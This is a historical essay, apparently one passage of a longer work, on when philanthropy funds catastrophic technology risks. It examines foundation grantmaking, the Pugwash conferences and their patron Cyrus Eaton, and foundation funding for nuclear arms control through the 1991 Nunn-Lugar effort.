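# When philanthropy funds catastrophic technology risks, and why it is often late

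## How foundations choose risks, and what counts as late

Charitable giving in the United States totalled $617.2 billion in 2025, and about two-thirds of it went to religion, human services, education and health (Giving USA, *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*, 2026). A very small part of such giving pays for work on global catastrophic risks, which could end industrial civilisation, kill most of humanity or permanently worsen its prospects. These include natural risks, such as asteroids, and risks from technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence.

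In *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014), the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that American donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. For every other risk on its list, it knew of no more than single-digit millions.

One plausible complaint is that this money also comes late, after presidents, newspapers and the big foundations already take a danger seriously. Testing that complaint requires some knowledge of how donors choose risks and a definition of "late" that can be applied to actual cases.

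### How a foundation decides

A private foundation is funded by an endowment, a stock of invested assets from a founder. According to the Ford Foundation's *How we make grants*, Ford began in 1936 with $25,000 from Edsel Ford, received the equivalent of almost $4 billion when Edsel and his father Henry died in the 1940s, and now holds $16 billion. It takes no donations, and its only income is investment returns.

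American law requires such a foundation to spend money each year. The IRS, the tax agency, sets the baseline at 5 per cent of the foundation's assets, minus debts incurred to buy them and excluding property it uses directly for its charitable work. For Ford that means about $800 million a year. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* lists penalties of 30 per cent of any shortfall and a further 100 per cent if the foundation does not make up the difference within 90 days of notice. A foundation may set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects. The rule governs how much a foundation spends each year but lets it choose the causes, so it can ignore every new danger for decades and still comply.

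A foundation's board, president and programme officers, the specialists who find and recommend grants, choose which subjects it funds. At the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian funder, the board has the final say. Its members are generalists, chosen more for judgement than for expertise, and three permanent seats belong to the Hewlett family. The foundation describes the board's approach as "responsive rather than proactive", meaning that staff make proposals and the board probes them. Existing programmes and their budgets have what the foundation calls a presumption of continuity.

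Programme officers mostly seek out grantees themselves. Ford makes about 1,400 grants a year and typically funds fewer than one in a hundred unsolicited applications. Ruth Levine of Hewlett told Devex, a news site on international development, that grantmaking is "a pretty relationship-based enterprise" and that Hewlett seldom holds open calls. Hewlett limits programme staff to eight-year terms partly for that reason.

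A scientist who has just worked out that a new technology could be disastrous may find that no programme officer covers the subject. If the scientist also knows nobody at the foundation, an unsolicited letter is unlikely to succeed. Even if a sympathetic officer takes up the subject, money is hard to find because the presumption of continuity protects existing programmes. An answer can therefore take ten years even when everyone involved is conscientious.

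Time-limited programmes offer foundations a partial remedy. Since 2015 the MacArthur Foundation's *New Work* has distinguished Enduring Commitments, in areas close to the foundation's identity, from Big Bets. The foundation's *What are Big Bets?* defines the latter as "time-limited investments in grantmaking with the potential for transformative change." An end date lets a board try a subject without promising to support it indefinitely, but the programme then ends on schedule, however serious the danger is by then.

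### Donors who decide alone

A living donor can skip most of this. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, gave away about $7 billion in 2025, nearly nine times Ford's required minimum. Her giving over five years came to $26.2 billion (Lake, 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*). Scott's team chose recipients through what it calls "quiet research" and often told them by telephone. One network of nonprofits got such a call in November 2021 (Fortune, 2022). Its national organisation and 40 of its 110 affiliates eventually received a total of $133.5 million. Scott later promised an open call for applicants.

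A single donor can therefore give billions in the time a foundation needs to commission a strategy review. But the donor's choice of risks depends on what they happen to have read or heard, and an outsider with a warning may not know whom to contact. Nearly three-quarters of billionaires have also so far given away less than 5 per cent of their wealth, according to Forbes data that Alexander Berger cites in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

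Berger works for Coefficient Giving, which falls between the two models because its donors are alive and can act quickly, but a professional staff does the choosing. Known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, it mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* describes how staff keep a long list of possible causes and make a quick "shallow" investigation of the promising ones. For the best of those, they read the academic literature, interview many more experts and sometimes make small grants in order to learn. Then they look for a programme officer, and they will stay out of some areas if they cannot find the right one. The exploration began in 2012 and produced its first focus areas in 2015 and 2016, so even a funder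 with billions of dollars that had set out to find neglected problems took three or four years to pick some.

### Why private money matters for catastrophic risks

Economists call protection from a global catastrophe a public good. Once it exists, everyone benefits, including people who haven't paid for it, so businesses provide too little of it. Even insurers give little attention to events this improbable, and GiveWell found that governments in rich countries often do the same. Its explanation is that much of the benefit goes to future generations, who cannot vote, and the rest is spread so thinly over people alive now that no group has a strong reason to lobby for it.

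Psychology makes matters worse. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Societies can learn to stop overfishing because they see the fish disappear, but they get no such experience with rare catastrophes. People judge how likely an event is by the examples that come to mind, and for these events they have none. Their concern also does not rise in proportion to the number of possible victims. Wiener adds that legal deterrence is weak. Past losses are a poor guide in any case. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) points out that the distribution of catastrophes is fat-tailed, so when one does occur, it may be far worse than anything before it.

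Wiener also concludes that the public tends to worry more than experts about ordinary, vivid hazards but less than experts about rare catastrophes. So there should be a period, perhaps a long one, when specialists are alarmed but voters are not, and an elected government has little reason to act. Private money could be useful during that period.

The political scientist Rob Reich argues in the Boston Review that foundations can pay for long, risky experiments because, unlike companies and politicians, they don't have to show quarterly results or win elections. The state can then take over the experiments that work. Foundations are too small to do much more than that, since the $117 billion they gave in 2025 is large for charity but tiny beside public budgets. A modest grant can still matter if it changes how a government spends. GiveWell noted that the US government put about $5 billion into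 biosecurity in 2012, while hardly any foundation worked on the subject.

The same freedom draws criticism. Reich quotes the judge Richard Posner, who called the perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". In *Philanthropy and global (dis)order*, a British Academy paper of February 2026, O'Connor reports the complaint that foundations, rather than the people affected, effectively decide which problems get attention and when. O'Connor answers that foundations earn their privileges only by taking risks and thinking long-term. But Reich's argument shows only that foundations can act early, and gives them no reason to. No voter or shareholder punishes a board for waiting until a subject is respectable. Reich concedes that well-informed observers, including the former foundation president Joel Fleishman, think foundations take too few risks.

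### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Funders who try to choose systematically often ask three things about a problem. Importance is how many individuals it affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention it gets from others, especially other large donors. Tractability is whether a funder has some clear way to make progress on it. One common way to make the test quantitative is to multiply three ratios:

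*good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)*

The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. A million dollars increases the resources of a $2 million field by 50 per cent, and those of a $200 million field by 0.5 per cent. Other things being equal, the grant to the small field does a hundred times as much good.

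GiveWell applied the criteria to catastrophic risks as a class in 2014. The risks did well on importance and neglectedness, which GiveWell then called "crowdedness", but badly on tractability, because humanity has little practice with such events, may have to get them right first time, and gives donors few signs of whether a grant has helped. GiveWell tentatively decided that the strengths outweighed the weakness. It also came to favour work on man-made risks over natural ones, partly because of a simple calculation. If nature had a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity in every 10,000 years, the chance of lasting 300,000 years, roughly the age of the species, would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. Humanity has lasted that long, so the natural danger is probably lower, whereas new technologies have no such record. GiveWell acknowledged that the inference about natural risks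 is weaker than it looks, since only survivors are around to make it.

The weak point of the formula is "other things being equal", because a grant to a neglected field is more valuable, but the field lacks most of what the grant needs to work. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) listed seven organisations that worked on such risks in general. Together they spent a few million dollars a year, and the two largest had budgets of about $1.1 million each. A donor with $50 million would have found almost nobody to give it to, because the field had little absorptive capacity, meaning it had too few people and organisations to spend more money well.

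Advice was scarce too. Open Philanthropy's review relied mainly on conversations with two people, Carl Shulman and Seth Baum, who both worked at organisations on the list. In a field that small, people who can judge a proposal usually stand to receive the grant.

It is also hard to tell whether a field is empty because everyone has overlooked the danger or because competent people have looked and found little in it. A funder can check this for diseases. Coefficient Giving's *Our Funding Criteria* compares spending on a disease with the years of healthy life lost to it. Berger uses a similar comparison to call Strep A neglected, because it kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but gets around a hundredth of the funding for vaccine research. A catastrophe that has never happened has no death toll, so a donor has to rely on somebody's estimate of its probability.

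The usual solution is field building, which means paying for people, centres, fellowships and meetings before anyone can say what they will produce. Berger reports that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far. Coefficient Giving now puts less weight on tractability than it did, because opportunities come and go without warning and several causes that had looked hopeless made progress. Berger also counts slowness among the organisation's largest regrets, citing lead poisoning, which looked very promising when first investigated but still had to wait for funding.

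### Four dates and two meanings of "late"

The claim to test is that philanthropists fund work on a technological danger only after it has gained mainstream recognition. Four dates are enough to check this claim for any given risk.

1. **The first well-argued public warning.** A passing remark or a novel does not count. The author has to explain how the harm would come about, in enough detail for other experts to dispute it.
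2. **The first grant.** Any private money for work on the danger qualifies, however little.
3. **The first large, lasting programme.** "Large" is relative to the field, so a few million dollars a year can be enough where total spending was one million. "Lasting" means a commitment of several years, as opposed to a single cheque.
4. **Mainstream recognition.** Heads of government, the mass media and large general-purpose foundations treat the danger as serious.

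The funding lag is the number of years from the warning to the large programme. Whether philanthropy was late depends instead on whether the large programme came before or after recognition. If the programme came first, the claim that philanthropy is late is false for that risk. If only a small grant came first, a weaker version of the claim still holds, that early money exists but is never substantial.

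The definition of recognition includes large general-purpose foundations. When one of them is the first big funder, its arrival is part of the evidence that the danger has gone mainstream, so the claim that philanthropy was late is almost true by definition. In such cases, the behaviour of governments and the press has to determine the date of recognition.

Funding can be "late" in two senses, which people confuse when they argue about philanthropy. It can come long after the warning, which is easy to calculate, or too late to affect the outcome, which is much harder to establish. A programme that starts thirty years after the warning is still in time if the technology takes forty years to arrive, but even a two-year delay is too long if laboratories need only eighteen months. Delay can also help, since a later donor knows more and has more people to fund. Economists and philosophers have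 built formal models of the trade-off between giving now and waiting, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy has studied how young fields grow.

The absence of a catastrophe does not show that funding came in time. GiveWell put the chance of extreme harm from its leading candidates at perhaps 1 per cent or more over the next 50 to 100 years. If the chance is 1 per cent without any philanthropy, there is a 99 per cent chance of avoiding such harm anyway. Whether money came in time therefore has to be judged by nearer results, such as a treaty, a law, a safer laboratory practice or a body of trained people, and by what would have happened without the grant.

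### What the historical record leaves out

Most of the evidence comes from risks that later became famous, and from funders with an interest in how the history is told. In its early years, Coefficient Giving looked for research on how philanthropy had succeeded, found surprisingly little, and paid historians to write about "major philanthropic success stories", including nuclear nonproliferation. Such studies can show how a success happened but not how often similar grants failed, because nobody commissioned histories of the failures.

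Omitted cases can bias judgments of lateness in either direction. Some donors presumably funded early work on dangers that came to nothing, or that the work helped to defuse before the public noticed, and leaving these cases out makes philanthropy look later than it was. Omitting warnings that were never funded and have since been forgotten makes it look more prompt. No one knows which group is larger.

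Published warnings are a skewed sample. Shulman told Open Philanthropy that people who believe a risk is large are more likely to publish an estimate of it, so the published estimates are probably too high. In hindsight, it is also easy to pick out the one early paper that proved right and forget that readers at the time saw it among many others that did not. For these reasons, a danger that never became a major public cause, such as molecular nanotechnology (the proposed building of materials and machines atom by atom), can be more informative than another famous one.

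## The Pugwash conferences and their dependence on one patron

By 1955 the danger of nuclear weapons was well known and governments were negotiating about disarmament, but scientists from the two sides of the Cold War had no regular place to discuss the subject in private. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs gave them one from 1957. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, their long-serving secretary general.

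Open Philanthropy paid for reviews of the history of success stories, including Pugwash. In *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, Holden Karnofsky (2019), then head of Open Philanthropy, saw a fairly strong case that Pugwash, a small group always short of money and funded mostly by donations, had influenced agreements between the superpowers. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton was the only donor for the group's first two meetings.

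### Eaton's offer

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The signatories of this Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had first tested in 1952, endangered the future of the human race. They asked scientists to meet and discuss what to do. Physicists in America and Britain had already founded organisations against the arms race in the 1940s (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). The manifesto differed from these earlier efforts by focusing on the hydrogen bomb and proposing a conference.

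Eaton wrote to Russell four days later and offered to pay for it if the scientists met at a lodge in Pugwash, his home village in Nova Scotia. He owned coal, iron and steel companies and a railway, and had just turned the lodge into a summer retreat for intellectuals. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer on condition that they meet in Monte Carlo. Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* (2020), based largely on Rotblat's papers, found that Russell's circle turned both men down because it hoped for money without conditions.

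The organisers never received that money. They wrote to wealthy people in various countries, who refused or made small contributions. Encouraged by the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, they planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain. Russell and Rotblat then accepted Eaton's offer, insisting that he keep the conference strictly separate from his other activities.

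Officially, twenty-two participants, four of them from the Soviet Union, met at the lodge in July 1957. According to Zaidi, in *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, there were twenty-three, but the organisers left the left-wing physicist Eric Burhop out of the official count so that the meeting would look more politically moderate. They were already worried about their credibility in America before Eaton caused them any trouble.

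### What Eaton supplied

Eaton also paid for all of the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in March 1958. His assistant, Betty Royon, and her secretaries ran the office, typed up each day's proceedings overnight and handled nearly 1,000 pages of material. They later sent the proceedings to heads of government. Royon's office also organised a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists, which Sachse thinks nobody else in the organisation could have managed.

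The third conference, in Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958, was the largest so far, and Austrian public funding made it possible. Hans Thirring, an Austrian physicist with good connections among the country's social democrats, did much to secure that funding. The Americans still had to raise money for their own travel. About a dozen donors gave a total of $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton, and no other gift exceeded $5,000.

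In the summer of 1959 the organisers tried to manage entirely without Eaton, holding a small meeting in Baden, near Vienna. Rotblat later judged it less effective than the earlier ones, probably because it was badly organised. By August they were back in Pugwash, where Eaton and his wife Anne took care of everything. Anyone replacing Eaton would have had to provide administrative support as well as money.

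### How the money became a liability

Eaton believed that capitalist and communist countries could live together and that personal contact would persuade them to. He constantly said so in public. In a television interview in May 1958 he compared American domestic surveillance unfavourably with Hitler's, and the chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities announced that Eaton would be subpoenaed, but no subpoena arrived. That September he visited the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Moscow and went straight on to the Vienna conference, where he insisted on giving one of the closing speeches. A year later he asked the organisers to endorse Khrushchev's disarmament proposals immediately.

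The worst publicity came in 1960. A summit in Paris collapsed that May after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. Khrushchev publicly insulted President Eisenhower, and the next day he delayed his flight to chat with the Eatons for twenty minutes in front of the cameras. In July, Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize, a Soviet award, at a ceremony in Pugwash.

This might not have affected the scientists if the public had distinguished them from their patron. But Eaton also held his own retreats in Pugwash, on education, the humanities and the Middle East, and people called those Pugwash conferences too. He did nothing to clear up the confusion. The organisers had made it worse by naming their Austrian meeting the "Third Pugwash Conference", after his village.

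How much this mattered depended on what the conferences were for. Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist and one of the leading organisers, described two aims in a letter to Rotblat in May 1959. One was to rouse scientists and public opinion, for which the organisers could ignore suspicions about their respectability. The other was to provide an indirect channel between governments, which required the trust of the people in power. Rabinowitch cared more about the second aim, and Eaton was a serious problem for it. The Soviet organisers were much less bothered. The chemist Alexander Topchiev told his colleagues that they were exaggerating and that there would have been no meetings without Eaton.

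The clearest financial cost was that, early in 1960, the Ford Foundation declined to support Pugwash or its planned conference in India. Zaidi found two reasons in Rotblat's papers: Pugwash was "too political for Ford", and Eaton seemed to be giving it enough already. Both come from the organisers' correspondence and minutes, so Ford may have had others. If they are right, Eaton's gifts discouraged other donors by making the cause look partisan and well funded.

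Attendance suffered as well. The organisers planned a conference in Moscow for April 1960 but postponed it twice because too few Americans with good government connections would come. Eaton was only part of the reason. It was also a US election year, the venue was the Soviet capital, and relations between the two countries were terrible.

In June the organising committee agreed to loosen its connection with Eaton without a formal break, because members feared his influence with the press and officials. On 13 September, a news agency quoted Eaton discussing the next session of "his" conference and why it would be in Moscow. Rabinowitch and two American colleagues, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied with a public letter, which appeared in several newspapers and in the October issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. They acknowledged that Eaton had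 funded three conferences in Canada and contributed substantially to the one in Austria, but denied that he had started the conferences or had any say in their content. They announced that from then on he could attend only as a guest.

The break may have worked. The Moscow conference finally took place that winter, and two of the Americans there, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, soon became advisers to President Kennedy. Sachse argues that the conferences became a useful channel to Washington only on the terms the Americans had insisted on. But the new administration valued scientific advice and might have used the channel anyway.

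The attacks continued after the break. In May 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a hostile study of Pugwash, with twelve pages on Eaton. According to the historian Paul Rubinson, its main charge was that Soviet scientists were manipulating naive Western ones. Dodd could have made that charge whoever had paid for the conferences. Russell also became an embarrassment because of his campaign against the Vietnam War. Some of the damage that the organisers blamed on Eaton was probably an ordinary consequence of meeting Soviet scientists during the Cold War.

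### Short of money in the 1960s

Pugwash had gained access to the White House but still had very little money. National groups paid for their own scientists to travel and sent an agreed annual sum to the central organisation, which for years could not afford a proper office. Some scientists stayed away because they could not pay the fare.

Karnofsky quotes figures for the American group from the review that Open Philanthropy funded. In 1963 its leaders thought they needed $50,000 a year (about $410,000 in 2019 dollars), but in most years they had roughly half that. Their income in 1964 was $21,000, and they spent all but $500 of it. In October 1965 they had about $12,400 left and could count on another $5,000 from the Christopher Reynolds Foundation, but they expected bills of $26,450, which left them about $9,000 short.

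The Ford Foundation began to give substantial help in 1965 and 1966, ten years after the manifesto and five or six years after Ford had refused. At one point it gave about $20,000 a year, and by the end of March 1966 the American group had $45,000 in hand. Ford's far larger grants to university centres for arms control began only in 1973.

Ford's gift was small for Ford, but it was 40 per cent of what the American group said it needed. If it lasted for several years, it would count as the first large, lasting programme for these meetings, with a funding lag of about one decade from 1955 and two from the first atomic warnings. People at Ford already knew the danger of nuclear weapons, so ignorance cannot explain the delay. A foundation can accept that a risk is serious and still consider the people working on it too controversial to fund.

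### Credit for the treaties

The claim that this money was well spent rests mainly on two agreements. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences.

The best evidence that Pugwash influenced the test ban comes from Wiesner. After the Moscow conference, he reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. He then became Kennedy's science adviser, and another official later remembered him as a driving force behind the negotiations. In 1987 Wiesner wrote that the contacts he had made at Pugwash had been very important to his efforts. The meetings could plausibly have contributed to the treaty, but the evidence depends heavily on participants' recollections.

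Pugwash was not the only path to the treaty. The American editor Norman Cousins also talked to Khrushchev in the early 1960s, and historians have studied his part in the breakthrough. Pugwash was supposed to create trust between scientists, but that trust did not get the treaty through the Senate. Most senators assumed the Soviets would cheat, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk told them the treaty did not rest on trust. If the meetings helped, they more likely did so by giving Wiesner information he could not get elsewhere. Rubinson has also argued that scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped keep nuclear deterrence in place and made a complete test ban impossible.

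The main study of Pugwash's role in the 1972 treaty is by Bernd Kubbig, who called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers". Karnofsky notes that people closely involved in negotiating both treaties credited the conferences directly. But Kubbig also examined a separate US-Soviet study group, and it is hard to divide the credit between that group and the conferences.

Much of the praise comes from interested parties. British Pugwash (2025) repeats the view that the conferences laid the foundations for major treaties. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, their American sponsor, calls their contributions vital in *Pugwash Conferences*. The EA Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* describes the evidence as relatively strong, though it relies on the same review as Karnofsky. By contrast, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) describe a "modest impact on world politics" in *Pugwash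 in the 21st Century*.

Better evidence may never turn up, because the meetings were private and the records are thin. Participants could speak freely because nobody would attribute their remarks outside the room, and the organising committee's minutes are often little more than a list of agenda items. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the meetings, the organisation's complicated structure and the lack of an institutional archive as obstacles, and notes that funding has had less attention than other topics. Historians have to work from personal papers, such as Rotblat's in Cambridge, Eaton's in Cleveland and those of the physicist Bernard Feld at MIT. Rotblat wrote the official history at a time when the committee wanted to correct the impression that Eaton was the founder.

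The meetings probably helped with both treaties, but nobody has shown that either would have failed without them. Karnofsky cautioned that he had seen only a literature review and no detailed case for impact. He also doubted that donors today could find many similar bargains, since far more philanthropic money is now available.

### What an early patron costs

Sachse agrees with Topchiev that there would have been no Pugwash conferences without Eaton. That may be too strong, since Onassis had also offered to pay and Austria found public money just a year after the first meeting. But without Eaton the scientists would probably have started later and might not have built up contacts before Kennedy took office. Ford's money arrived in time for the 1972 treaty but after the test ban, the achievement for which Pugwash gets the most credit.

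Eaton could move so quickly because he had no board to persuade and did not mind being called pro-Soviet. For the same reasons, nobody could control him afterwards. Khrushchev valued having an American capitalist as a sponsor because it made Pugwash look less like a communist front, and Zaidi cites research suggesting that Eaton's involvement helped to win over the Chinese government. But his reputation hurt the organisers in Washington, where they most needed a hearing.

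The Pugwash organizers had seen the danger in 1957 and asked Eaton to keep his activities separate, but they could not enforce the agreement while they needed him to pay for the next meeting. Several medium-sized donors would have given them more freedom, but they had looked for such donors without success. Work on AI risk later relied on a few donors too.

The organizers were not free of Eaton even after the public break. When he wanted to attend a conference in India in 1963, Rabinowitch expected him to be disruptive but felt he had earned the right to come, and suggested inviting him only for the last few days. Four years later, John Voss of the American Academy was raising money for a conference in Ronneby, Sweden, and wondered whether Eaton was one of the "untouchables". He went on to ask Eaton for $10,000.

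## Arms control research and the Nunn-Lugar Act, 1973 to 1991

In the mid-1960s the Ford Foundation finally gave the Pugwash scientists tens of thousands of dollars. In March 1973 its board set aside $4.5 million for university research and teaching on international security and arms control, which means limiting weapons by agreement without necessarily abolishing them. In 1991 a study by researchers at a centre that Ford had paid to set up helped persuade the US Senate to spend defence money on dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons.

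That law was the Nunn-Lugar Act of December 1991. In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, the historian Soskis (2013) thought the evidence of philanthropy's effect was clearer here than in the other cases he had studied. By 1991 Ford was no longer the main funder, and funding had gone through a decade of protest and a sudden boom.

### Ford's university centres

McGeorge Bundy, the Ford Foundation's president, had been a dean at Harvard and then national security adviser to President Kennedy. Under Kennedy he had opposed informal contacts between American and Soviet scientists. By the early 1970s he was worried that the people who had learned about arms control since the Second World War would retire without successors. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had attended the first Pugwash meeting, shared this worry. According to Harvard legend, the two men sketched the idea of university centres on a napkin, over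 a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado.

Bundy, Ford's president, convened a panel of consultants and put its report to the board, avoiding the foundation's usual procedures. Doty already knew him, and an outsider could hardly have got an answer so quickly. Ford chose the universities itself. Harvard received $3 million and founded its Center for Science and International Affairs, while Cornell received $400,000 over five years for a programme it had started in 1970. MIT, Stanford and an institute in Geneva also received grants. The Harvard centre had 11 fellows in its first year, 21 in its second and more than 400 over the next 25 years.

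Ford wanted to build the field by training experts and replenishing its stock of ideas. It also tried to make the field permanent. In 1978 it offered Cornell a $500,000 endowment on condition that the university add $250,000 and contribute another $30,000 a year, rising over time. Cornell provided some office space and administrative help but never the annual money, and in 1983 one of its vice-presidents suggested in a memo that the university might be "delinquent".

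Ford's big grants came eighteen years after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and close to thirty after the first atomic warnings. Ford had made smaller grants before, including one in the early 1960s for a study group of Harvard and MIT professors. According to Krepon in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, arms control theory began, mostly in universities, at the start of the Kennedy administration, so the basic ideas came well before the big grants. Presidents had been negotiating over nuclear weapons for years by 1973. But public fear of nuclear war was low at the time, so Ford was not responding to a panic.

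Some people on the left disliked arms control altogether. The agreements of the 1970s regulated the arms race but did not stop it, and each side accumulated tens of thousands of weapons while negotiations continued. The Ford Foundation had chosen the approach to nuclear weapons that people in government found easiest to accept.

### Money for the freeze movement

Other grants went to activists. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, Ford, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Rockefeller Family Fund spent about $7 million building up anti-nuclear groups from 1974 to 1982, or less than $800,000 a year combined. Some of it probably paid for other causes, since the "nuclear freeze" movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, appeared only around the time of Ronald Reagan's election in 1980.

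The movement held its first rally in 1981 and peaked in 1982 with a huge gathering in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. In 1984 the Democratic Party put freeze language in its platform. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mainly conservative donors, says a few rich funders were central to these events. Opponents of a protest movement often portray it as the work of its donors, and foundations like to credit their grantees for good laws. The Roundtable's figures do not show how many people would have marched without the money, but they do show that some private money reached the activists before the crowds gathered.

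In 1981 a board member of the American Civil Liberties Union in San Francisco started the Ploughshares Fund to coordinate gifts to peace groups. It collects money from individuals and foundations and passes on roughly half, so donors who know nothing about disarmament can leave the choice of groups to somebody who does. It has since given these groups more than $100 million. In 1985, three years after the protests peaked, Joan Kroc, who had inherited the McDonald's fortune, spent millions on disarmament advocacy, including newspaper and magazine advertisements.

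### Carnegie and MacArthur

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that Andrew Carnegie created in 1911, entered the field in 1983. Its new president, David Hamburg, was a psychiatrist who had helped organise a 1978 Pugwash conference on preventing crises. He spent his first year reviewing what the foundation should do, and in autumn 1983 the trustees approved four programmes. One was on avoiding nuclear war, and the others covered education, child development and developing countries.

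Market gains made this easier, since a foundation with growing income can take on a new subject without cutting as much from its old ones. In Carnegie Corporation's *Annual Report 1983* (1983), Hamburg wrote that the foundation's assets had risen sharply in value and that it could budget about $20 million for grants in the next fiscal year, some $7 million more than in the last.

Hamburg called nuclear war the overriding problem facing humanity. He cited studies projecting that a billion people would die in the first weeks, and a new study of "nuclear winter", a fall in temperature that could ruin agriculture across the Northern Hemisphere. He also wrote that foundations were free to take up problems only dimly visible on the horizon. Nuclear war, however, was already a well-known danger, and Hamburg himself observed that worldwide fear of it had returned after almost two decades.

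Hamburg's plan was more original than his timing. Carnegie would pay a few strong universities to bring physicists together with specialists in psychology, ethics and Soviet politics. It would also make what he called "linkage" grants to connect these scholars with policymakers. Carnegie went on to support dinners in Washington for grantees and officials, week-long seminars for members of Congress, and regular exchanges with Soviet scholars.

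The MacArthur Foundation followed in 1984. Jerome Wiesner, who had gone from the Pugwash meeting in Moscow to the Kennedy White House, was now on its board. He spent two years planning a programme with two other board members, the virologist Jonas Salk and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. They hired Ruth Adams, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, to run it. Adams had been the only woman at the first Pugwash conference. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* describes the field it entered as "underfunded and underdeveloped", although Ford had been paying for university centres for eleven years.

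MacArthur promised $25 million over three years. The largest first-round grant, $6.24 million, paid for 34 fellowships a year for five years through the Social Science Research Council. Harvard, MIT and Stanford each received $250,000 a year to spend more or less as they liked. Activist groups got almost nothing in that round, partly because there were too many such groups, Wiesner told Physics Today (*MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control*, 1985). Some of the people who had led the freeze later received individual grants.

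No complete record of foundation spending on nuclear war exists for these years, but its growth can be estimated. Physics Today reported that the MacArthur programme roughly doubled foundations' total annual spending on international security. MacArthur spent about $8.3 million a year, so the other foundations must have been spending about the same, and the new total was around $17 million. Carnegie had begun a year earlier, so the total had probably more than doubled since 1982.

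| Money | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's university appropriation, 1973, if spent over five years | $4.5 million | $0.9 million |
| Ford and two Rockefeller funds, anti-nuclear groups, 1974–1982 | $7 million | $0.8 million |
| All other foundations, international security, just before MacArthur's programme | not known | about $8 million |
| MacArthur's first commitment, from 1985 | $25 million | $8.3 million |
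| MacArthur's peace programme during Adams's seven years as director | $133 million | $19 million |

These comparisons are rough, because "international security" includes more than nuclear weapons and American prices more than doubled between 1973 and 1985. Even so, if the estimate is about right, MacArthur alone was spending more each year by the end of the 1980s than all foundations combined had spent in 1985. The biggest increase came within three years of the biggest protests. MacArthur had begun planning around the time of the 1982 gathering, so some of the gap was the time needed to design a programme.

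Brookings, a think tank in Washington, received seven MacArthur grants between December 1984 and December 1989, the last for $5 million over five years. With money from MacArthur and Carnegie, John Steinbruner at Brookings, William Perry at Stanford and Ashton Carter at Harvard developed an approach they called cooperative security, in which the two superpowers would be open with each other about their weapons and work together to keep them safe. By 1991 Carter was directing the Harvard centre founded with Ford's money.

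### The failed amendment

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Shortly afterwards, Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest when a participant invited him to Moscow. Nunn met Gorbachev and left convinced that the Soviet government might lose control of its weapons.

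The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons. If it broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus would inherit the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world, and none of them had any experience of looking after one.

Les Aspin, chairman of the equivalent committee in the House of Representatives, had meanwhile proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid for the Soviet Union. He and Nunn combined their ideas in an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment covered food and medicine, help with storing and dismantling weapons, the conversion of arms factories, the clean-up of military sites, and housing for retired missile officers.

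Nunn and Aspin withdrew the amendment in mid-November. Neither chamber had included such a measure in its version of the bill, the White House had given little support, and polls showed that Americans did not want to send aid to Moscow. Some senators had told Nunn they could not defend the idea in a one-minute sound bite.

### Nine days in November

Carter and his Harvard colleagues had by then finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a Carnegie-funded study of who controlled the Soviet arsenal and what could go wrong. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* argued that the system of control was already weak and that revolution, secession or civil disorder could break it, leaving bombs, nuclear material or weapons experts available to whoever could get hold of them. Carter told Nunn that a system for guarding weapons is only as stable as the society around it. The study recommended that the United States pay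 to help the successor governments secure the arsenal, but it did not yet have an audience with the power to act on this.

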